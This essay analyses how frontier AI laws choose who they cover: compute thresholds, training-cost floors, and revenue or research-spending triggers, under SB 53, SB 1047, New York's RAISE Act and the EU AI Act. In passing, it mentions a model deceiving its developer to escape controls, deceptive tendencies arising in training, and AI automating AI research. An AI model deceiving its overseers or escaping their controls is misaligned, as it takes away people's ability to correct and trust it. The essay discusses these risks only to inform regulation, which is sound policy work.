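Older estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls were fairly close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares three in which it halved every six to eight months, or fell about three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold a year. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, estimates that the compute needed falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic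 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it halves every two months.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a model that needed exactly 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same capability in January 2027 | In January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 |
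| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At the slowest rate, a developer could match that model after two years with a training run just above the EU's threshold. At the fastest rate, the run would fall below even the 10^23 figure that the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure tracks the model that reached each level of a capability index with the least training compute, so it measures how quickly followers catch up. It also depends on the author's subjective weighting of the levels. Mertens and colleagues found something similar at low capability levels. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score, first reached in January 2023, fell 50-fold by early 2025, or about sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Over roughly the same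 period, progress shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed only 7.5-fold. Much of the rest came from techniques that only some companies had.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) partly supports compute thresholds. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older network design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale, so a company with a small budget gains less from them than the averages suggest, and efficiency may make dangerous capabilities widely available more slowly than the table implies. However, this evidence covers only pre-training up to 2023, and it is hard to reconcile with how cheaply small models improved afterwards.

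Heim and Koessler answer the efficiency objection differently. They argue that leading companies also benefit from better algorithms, so new dangers should still appear first in the largest training runs, and that the regulator can adjust the compute threshold as the field changes. This works for a law meant to give early warning, but less well for one meant to prevent a fixed harm. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone build a weapon that kills 50 people, a model with the same ability trained with a tenth of the compute is just as dangerous.

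### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many observers had expected a much larger pre-training run instead. The release exposed gaps in the case for compute thresholds, one in how they account for training and one in how they account for use.

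In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% for any language model they knew of. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10–20% of all training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. The EU and the states count post-training, so their laws still cover this computation.

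An operation used in post-training can improve a model much more than one used in pre-training. The Institute for Law & AI reports that many enhancements made after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total counted under the law is 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold. If the reinforcement learning helps as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, the model performs like one pre-trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold perhaps ten times lower to leave room for such gains.

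The laws do not count inference compute, the computation done when a model is used. A reasoning model usually does better when it has more time to work on a question, and a user can also ask many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found none that imposes duties based on inference compute. Two customers could therefore get very different levels of ability from the same model without changing its legal status.

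Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California Report, reply that training compute still matters because, when two models get the same amount of inference compute, the one that took more compute to train usually does better. This supports using training compute to rank models, but it doesn't justify a fixed threshold, because extra inference can raise the abilities of every model on both sides of it. Adding an inference threshold would also be hard, since developers rarely publish data on inference compute and cannot know in advance how much each customer will buy.

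OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, is the clearest case of a strong model trained with modest compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that it matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP and o3-mini probably less, because it is small. If so, o3-mini falls below even the EU's threshold.

Other comparisons are weaker. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly under the 3.6 × 10^25 of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its range for the newer model runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Epoch AI estimated the older model's compute from its benchmark scores, because Anthropic had not published enough detail for a direct calculation. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also assumes that compute tracks capability,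 so its estimates are a poor test of whether it does.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, extends the objection to nearly every frontier rule, arguing that these rules assume progress comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. Press reports had said the leading laboratories were disappointed with their latest big runs, and good training text was running short. If progress came from several cheaper techniques instead, more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators would no longer have a short list of firms to watch.

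Scaling has not clearly slowed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of compute, so a shift toward it changes what developers use compute for more than whether they need it. Caputo's warning applies better to small reasoning models like o3-mini than to the largest systems.

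### How a fixed threshold errs in both directions

More and more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold as training budgets grow, while efficient models fall below it. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

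Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on trends in spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models released. Lawyers and policy groups were still citing the forecast in mid-2026.

| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | About 10 | 61 |
| Median scenario | About 30 | 235 |
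| Aggressive scenario | About 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, spending levels off once the clusters already under construction are finished. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030. The forecast leaves out unannounced models and counts a base model and its later versions as one, so a regulator that examined each version separately would have more models to review than the table shows. The handful of models that Crowell & Moring counted in July 2026 is closer to the conservative scenario.

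Even so, 10^26 operations no longer marks the frontier. If the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, the largest now takes about 8 × 10^27 operations, some 80 times the American threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that covering the many models above that threshold would spread a small regulator's attention too thin and burden companies that pose little risk.

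The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can include a weaker model and miss a stronger one. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so a new model with the same training compute and abilities would be presumed to pose systemic risk. A model like o3-mini, which is far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and coding, probably would not. The Commission can correct either result, but Caputo doubts that it has the staff to examine every general-purpose model and expects 10^25 FLOP to be the cutoff in practice.

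### Which way the number should move

Whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold to fix these errors depends on the purpose of the law. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI". One covers models at or near the leading edge, whose abilities nobody yet understands. A law aimed at these models needs a threshold that rises as the largest training runs grow. The other meaning covers every model above some level of danger, however old, and a law aimed at those needs a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient.

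Toner and Fist prefer the first meaning because it directs regulators toward what they know least about. Its drawback is that the law stops covering models once they become ordinary, even though they may not be safe. The second meaning keeps those models covered, but it brings in more developers every year, including start-ups and universities. In the extreme case, *The Closing Window* (2026) argues, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

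Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise the threshold, even under the second meaning. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may become better at defending itself. They treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. A regulator that automatically lowered the threshold in line with the 60-fold estimate could soon be supervising thousands of harmless models.

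### Three ways to update it

**Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.** The Commission does this by delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without reopening the whole. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler think including hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation lets more developers cross the threshold but doesn't make a model trained with a given amount of compute more dangerous.

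The Act is also unclear about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean that the threshold should rise as those models advance. The usual argument for lowering it is that algorithmic improvements let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

**California requires yearly advice but leaves the decision to the legislature.** This protects developers from sudden changes, but if a bill takes a year to pass, the compute needed for a given capability could fall another three- or tenfold in the meantime. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 1047 would have let a new state body update its compute thresholds, although Arnold and Bernardo write that the final draft adjusted only for inflation.

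Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They understand that legislators hesitate because companies fear surprises and an agency might lack expertise or stretch the law to cover ordinary chatbots. They propose a regular review with advance notice, and a purpose clause that limits what the agency may do. The clause could, for instance, confine updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. California has the regular review but has not delegated the power to make updates.

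**A relative threshold moves automatically.** Heim and Koessler describe one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Hooker would use a percentile of the models released each year and replace compute alone with an index of several measures. Either would prevent the steady growth in the number of covered models, but a developer's duties would depend on what its rivals do.

Epoch AI's estimates show how abrupt that could be. Just before Grok-3, the largest model with a numerical estimate on its list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so a one-tenth rule would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all between 3.6 and 3.8 × 10^25, would then have fallen below the threshold without becoming any less dangerous. A percentile is steadier, but it selects the same share of models however dangerous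 they are.

Another automatic method would adjust compute for efficiency, as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set its threshold at 10^26 operations "at 2026 efficiency", and the actual number would fall each year. The Institute for Law & AI notes that there is no agreed way to calculate this "effective compute". Estimates of efficiency progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year, so after two years the adjusted threshold could be anywhere between 2.8 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

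Lawmakers mostly kept the existing compute thresholds in 2026. The EU's July amendments left 10^25 in place, while New York and Illinois adopted California's 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House, also uses 10^26. It would prefer that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track risk more closely, but developers would find it harder to tell before training whether the law would cover them.

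Updating the threshold helps only as long as compute remains informative. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even frequent, expert updates won't keep the threshold useful if inference and reinforcement learning keep driving progress, or if AI systems that do AI research discover much more efficient designs. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as the number. The Commission can do part of this, since Article 51 also lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to classify models. In California, replacing compute with another metric would require a new law.

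## The cost of a training run as a trigger

Two American frontier bills combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost in dollars: the final version of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025. The cost tests were meant to spare developers who could not afford such a run. As a side effect, the set of covered models changed whenever the price of computing changed, which does not happen with a compute threshold alone.

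### SB 1047's two pairs of lines

Under the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a new model was a "covered model" only if its training exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning exceeded lower compute and cost thresholds.

| | Operations | Cost of that computing |
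|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million |
| Fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 | More than $10 million |
| Who could change the figures | Government Operations Agency, from January 2027 | Only the legislature, apart from yearly inflation adjustments |

Developers had to reasonably assess the cost of the compute themselves, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount would therefore have used the same rental prices as everyone else. Price changes during a run could not alter a model's status, because the assessment used prices from the start of training.

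The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* both note that the agency could not change the dollar figures. Arnold and Bernardo's remark that the final draft adjusted only for inflation is right about the cost thresholds but not the compute thresholds.

The fine-tuning thresholds were far above the amount of training that can change a model's behavior. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, compared the roughly 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 at which, according to OpenAI, fine-tuning starts to have an effect. The original developer remained responsible for models fine-tuned below the thresholds, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model would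 stay safe after others had retrained it that much.

### Why the bill gained a cost floor

In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 used only a compute threshold and a test of benchmark performance, with no dollar figure (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024). Investors worried that a fixed number of operations would apply to start-ups as computing got cheaper. Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned in an interview published by the firm, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), that the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models".

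Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, first answered that such models already cost too much for start-ups. On May 20, 2024, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that a model at the compute threshold would cost over $100 million "today" and promised to consider changing the definition. This didn't guarantee that the cost would stay that high in later years, so in June he added the figure to the bill. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said at the town hall where he announced the change, according to Transformer.

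The June amendment also deleted the benchmark test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *SB 1047 is weakened* that the bill would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter. The old wording would have covered cheaper models as better training methods helped them catch up, whereas the new wording would drop models as computing became cheaper.

The fine-tuning rule changed three times that summer. In early June, it made a company responsible for a model if the company fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the model's original training compute. Later that month, the threshold became 3 × 10^25 operations. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained in a letter to Wiener that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and amendments later that month added the $10 million floor. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin promised in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments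 Overview* that smaller fine-tuning runs would "never produce obligations under the bill".

### New York's first version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, set three cost thresholds. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

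The total-spending test made a difference only for companies that only distilled models, because anyone who had trained a frontier model from scratch had already spent more than $100 million. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's frontier model would have produced a frontier model, but it would not have been a large developer, or had any duties, until it had made 17 such models. The distillation clause therefore applied mainly to the large laboratories' own smaller models. It covered a smaller model only if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, which excluded clearly weaker copies.

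As introduced, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set no minimum cost for distilled models. A large laboratory would have needed a safety protocol for every close copy it distilled from a frontier model, even one that cost a few thousand dollars. The $5 million threshold added later removed this requirement for copies that cost less.

The amendments Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed all of these cost tests and the distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the current trigger, which is the same as California's. Some summaries still report the old trigger. The National Law Review, for example, lists the $100 million compute cost and distillation next to the revenue figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) has the current figures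 but labels the revenue line "Cost Threshold".

### What goes into the price

Midha asked whether the cost of a model includes data, researchers' salaries, human feedback, earlier training runs or, for a fine-tuned model, the cost of the original. A June 2024 coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) said training costs are hard to state and predicted that regulators would investigate companies' finances.

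The bills answered most of these questions. Both counted only the cost of computing, not data or salaries, and used market prices, so a regulator would mainly have needed to know which chips a developer used and for how long. SB 1047 counted only the fine-tuner's own computing toward its fine-tuning thresholds. New York counted only the "final training run", while California's definition didn't mention failed or experimental runs. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* called New York's definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope".

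Even with these rules, the estimated cost depends heavily on the hardware. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) estimated the cost of a run of 10^26 operations in March 2024. On Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour, using fast 8-bit arithmetic, the run would cost $69 million. On the older A100 at 80 cents an hour, using 16-bit arithmetic, it would cost $119 million. Clark suggested adding 50% for bugs and cluster failures, which would bring the H100 run to $104 million. Under SB 1047, the H100 run would have been exempt unless the developer had to count the computing lost to those bugs and failures.

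### One run at several prices

Take a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 × 10^7

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model. The bill would not have covered the same model at $1.40 per chip-hour, because the run would cost $97 million. The run reaches the bill's $100 million threshold at $1.44 per chip-hour. Below that price, a developer has to use more than 10^26 operations to spend $100 million, so the cost threshold determines whether the model is covered.

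| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations a model had to exceed to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

The cost threshold also limited how far the agency could tighten the rule. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 in 2027, models trained with between 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 operations would have stayed exempt because they cost less than $100 million.

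The $10 million fine-tuning floor would have had little effect at first. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the floor would have exempted no one until the price fell below 48 cents. It would mainly have protected developers if the compute threshold were later lowered.

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the trend Heim and Koessler cited, the cost of the $139 million run falls below $100 million in about a year. But rental prices rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for the H100, driven by demand for AI models and coding agents. By mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour by one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The same run would cost $190 million at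 the first price and $245 million at the second, so SB 1047 would still have covered it.

The gap between those two prices matters more for a run that uses 8-bit arithmetic, which takes half as many chip-hours at Clark's speed. Such a run would cost $95 million at the transaction price and $123 million at the advertised price. SB 1047 referred to "average market prices" without specifying which kind. The first version of New York's bill specified published prices, which suggests the advertised figure.

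The starting date could matter just as much. The South Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives an H100 rental price of $3.28 on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier. At those prices, the 8-bit run would have cost $93 million if it started in early August and $114 million in early September.

Newer chips make the valuation even harder. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median hourly price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Newer chips do more work per hour and the mix of chips on offer changed, so the rise does not mean that computing became more than twice as expensive. The trigger depends on the price per operation, and neither bill said whether to calculate it from the developer's own type of chip or from an average of all chips for rent.

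### Protection for start-ups, and the models that escape

Andreessen Horowitz still called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that start-ups routinely spent more than that on training. It cited the many start-ups that had raised well over $100 million from investors, but the amount a company raises doesn't show what it spends on computing for one model. The firm also argued that the bill would cover anyone who modified a covered model. The final text was narrower, defining a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past both thresholds.

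The firm's prediction that Moore's Law would soon bring in many start-ups did not fit the amended bill either, because the cost floor meant that a start-up could reach the threshold only by spending more. The firm's stronger argument was that training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so some start-ups would have to spend enough to reach it in order to compete. A month before the firm's letter, Wiener had argued in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that only large laboratories train models at that cost, and that they had already promised to do the safety testing the bill required. The sponsors had the better case on this point, because a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can probably afford to test it.

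The coalition letter made a stronger objection. One company might train a model just above the line and be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor trained a similar model six months later, at lower prices, and had no duties. The bill allowed this. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post defended the result by arguing that new dangers should appear first in the largest models, which the bill covered. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in much the same way. Another commenter thought governments would usually have time to respond before $100 million was enough to train a truly dangerous model, but not if the danger arrived very soon or followed a sudden improvement in algorithms.

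Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 operations and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". One of the leading models of early 2025 would therefore have been below both SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds. Newsom had warned when he vetoed the bill that smaller models could also be dangerous.

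The cost floor accounts for only a small part of this gap. Once it sets the effective threshold, the largest exempt run doubles in size if prices halve over 2.1 years. If efficiency triples each year, the slowest rate in the earlier comparison, each operation becomes about ten times as productive over the same period. Most of the equally capable models that fell outside SB 1047 would therefore also fall outside a plain compute threshold like SB 53's. The benchmark test could have covered them, so deleting it probably weakened the bill more than adding the cost floor did.

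The Assembly committee accepted that the legislature might have to revisit the cost threshold if the cost of training runs of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and the resulting models proved broadly capable of causing critical harm. But the bill would not have required developers to test these exempt models for such harm, so the legislature would have depended on voluntary testing, outside researchers or an incident to learn that the threshold needed to change.

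## The developer's revenue and research spending as triggers

None of the three state frontier laws sets a minimum training cost. Their second condition, after the compute threshold, is the developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an entity-based trigger, meaning it depends on the company rather than on a particular model or use. Annual spending on AI research is another. No state has adopted it, but it would cover developers that spend heavily on research and have too little revenue to meet a revenue test.

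### Two tiers of duty

A company that meets the compute threshold is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $500 million. Revenue from any line of business counts, so a group that sells groceries can pass the revenue threshold without earning anything from AI.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, lists what each tier must do in California.

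| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
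| Risks from internal use | None | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| False statements | Make none about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Respect legal protections for employees who work on safety incidents | Run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates |

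The lower tier's report contains almost nothing about danger, and a developer could complete it with information from an ordinary product page. Companies with revenue below $500 million don't have to publish the safety framework, which explains which capabilities a company considers catastrophic, how it guards its model weights and how it decides whether to use a model internally. They therefore tell the public little about how they handle these risks unless something goes wrong, and even then the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

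New York and Illinois divide developers' duties in much the same way. Both also require large frontier developers to file information about their ownership and business with a state agency and keep it current, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### From no revenue test to $500 million

In early July 2025, California's SB 53 had no revenue test. Its main duties all applied to a "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A legislative committee's July 2025 analysis of the bill records that Senator Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, and noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal on July 7, nine days before the hearing.

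The committee presented this amendment as an answer to the California Report's doubts about relying on compute alone. But adding a revenue condition can only exempt developers from the law, and Bommasani and colleagues were wary of revenue thresholds too. The committee's other reason for the amendment, protecting start-ups, is easier to defend.

In September, the revenue threshold rose to $500 million as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. The same amendments created the lower tier. For companies that had crossed the compute threshold, the two changes worked in different directions:

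| Revenue in the preceding year | After the July amendment | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No developer duties | Lower-tier duties |
| $300 million | All duties | Lower-tier duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties |

The September version of the bill also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, which matters for entity-based regulation. Under the July version, a large developer that left a model out of its safety protocol had to explain why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. The September version automatically excluded a rich company's small but very capable reasoning model, although it still covered the company itself.

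The July version would also have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not to cover less well-resourced developers. If the Attorney General found that those developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office could only submit a report and a proposal to the legislature. The final law replaced this power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, which may recommend criteria based on capabilities as well as new numerical thresholds.

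New York replaced its cost tests with California's two tiers in March 2026, and Illinois adopted the same structure that summer.

### What revenue measures

Compute serves as a proxy for danger. The California committee describes large frontier developers as "better-resourced", which explains the added revenue condition as a proxy for the ability to pay for safety work. The expensive duties apply only to companies that meet both conditions.

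Revenue is a convenient proxy because companies already calculate it for their accounts, tax authorities and investors. A developer knows early in the year which tier it is in for the next twelve months. Outsiders can check the figure for listed companies, but not always for private ones.

But revenue counts only what customers pay. An AI laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors, hire hundreds of researchers and train very large models before it sells anything. Such a company can afford a safety framework, yet the state laws treat it like a start-up. A trigger based on research spending would cover it, because that spending includes money spent on AI whether it came from customers or investors.

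### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest argument for a spending test in July 2025, while SB 53 was still in the legislature. They start with the weaknesses of compute thresholds, including those created by the growing importance of reinforcement learning and inference. They also raise a problem that gets harder as AI takes over more research. If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, a legislature would have to decide whether the second model is covered too, and whether the answer changes if human researchers contributed half the idea.

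Ball and Ramakrishnan then consider using tests for dangerous properties as the trigger. Researchers still disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them, and dangerous behavior may emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess. A law that applied only after a developer found something dangerous would also give developers a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this incentive would be especially harmful because the public learns much of what it knows about these risks from the companies.

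The next step is the most distinctive. Some serious risks, they argue, do not come from any single model:

- A developer may fail to protect an algorithmic secret, and a foreign government may use it to build powerful models of its own.
- An employee may sabotage the systems that a company relies on to detect dangerous behavior.
- Dozens or hundreds of small models may work together as one system, although each took little compute to train.
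- A company may combine a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens with a weaker model that does.

Rules about individual models would miss much of this. Rules about uses have a different weakness, which is that users can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that arose during training. These rules can also apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that influence important decisions. They argue that a business could have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

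The remaining option is to regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted between five and ten American firms that build frontier systems, and governments have long regulated corporations. They compare AI developers with banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and whose legal duties often depend on their size. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can examine drugs one product at a time.

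The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but less well for one that anyone can download. A company that hosts its model can change the model, its safeguards or connected tools at any time, and an error may affect hundreds of millions of users. Once the weights are public, the original developer controls little of what happens next, and the release resembles shipping a drug more than running a bank.

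### A $1 billion research test

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This means developing or training advanced models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of achieving general abilities comparable to human cognition. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with other conditions.

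A spending trigger also makes some duties easier to write. SB 53 requires a report with each "new" or substantially modified frontier model, so a developer must decide which updates qualify. Under an entity-based law, the developer could instead report at fixed intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys, and report major decisions between those dates. It wouldn't matter whether the developer called a change a new model, an update or a new system.

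Their claim that such a threshold would need less frequent updating is more doubtful. If the trends described earlier continue, with compute for the largest models growing fivefold a year and computation per dollar doubling every 2.1 years, spending on the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year:

5 ÷ 2^(1/2.1) ≈ 3.6

At that rate, a company would go from a $100 million training run to a $1.3 billion one in two years. The list of leading companies may change slowly, but a $1 billion threshold that covers only those companies at first could cover second-rank companies within a few years. Falling computing prices would also let a company below the threshold train larger models on the same budget.

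The rule would also need to define research spending carefully. A company could dispute whether chips it rents to customers by day and uses for experiments at night count as research spending, or how to divide an engineer's salary between a chatbot and a search engine. SB 1047's cost test avoided these questions by counting only the computing for one model, valued at market prices. A test based only on yearly compute spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as an alternative, would be easier to audit than one based on the whole research budget.

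### What its supporters concede

One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is that a developer might divide its spending among several companies. They think courts already have tools against this and that it would be easy to notice in so small an industry.

They find the second more troubling. If models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, a law for the largest developers would miss much of the danger. They still think such a law would be needed, because the leading companies would pose risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for other developers. A separate entity-based law might work if only a few smaller firms had the dangerous capability. They would put more weight on making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack if many smaller firms had it, and they worry that controls on possessing powerful models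 would threaten personal liberty.

The Institute for Law & AI would instead start with training compute and combine it with other tests. The disagreement is partly about which developers a legislature is more worried about missing. A company with a research budget of $600 million could train a frontier model and stay below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, but a compute test would catch it. If a company spends $5 billion and gets its best results from small models, a compute test might miss those models, but a spending test would cover the company.

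Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warn that a compute threshold can cover too much and too little at the same time. A monetary threshold can do the same. As AI sales grow, ordinary software companies will pass $500 million in revenue, while a laboratory that sells nothing will stay below that figure however capable its models become.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which one large model triggers duties that cover the whole company. They call it a possible intermediate step. SB 53 partly takes this approach, since the safety framework it requires must cover weight security, internal governance and internal use as well as model tests. The September 2025 amendments weakened the approach by limiting the framework to frontier models, and the revenue condition excluded companies without large sales.

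California may soon reconsider these choices. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says that early decisions, including which companies the law should cover, will shape California's approach for years. It also says that the state will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Revenue is a particularly poor guide to that risk, because a laboratory that uses its models only to build better models might be most dangerous before it sells anything. With no revenue, it would fall in the state's lower tier, which would not require it to report on internal use.

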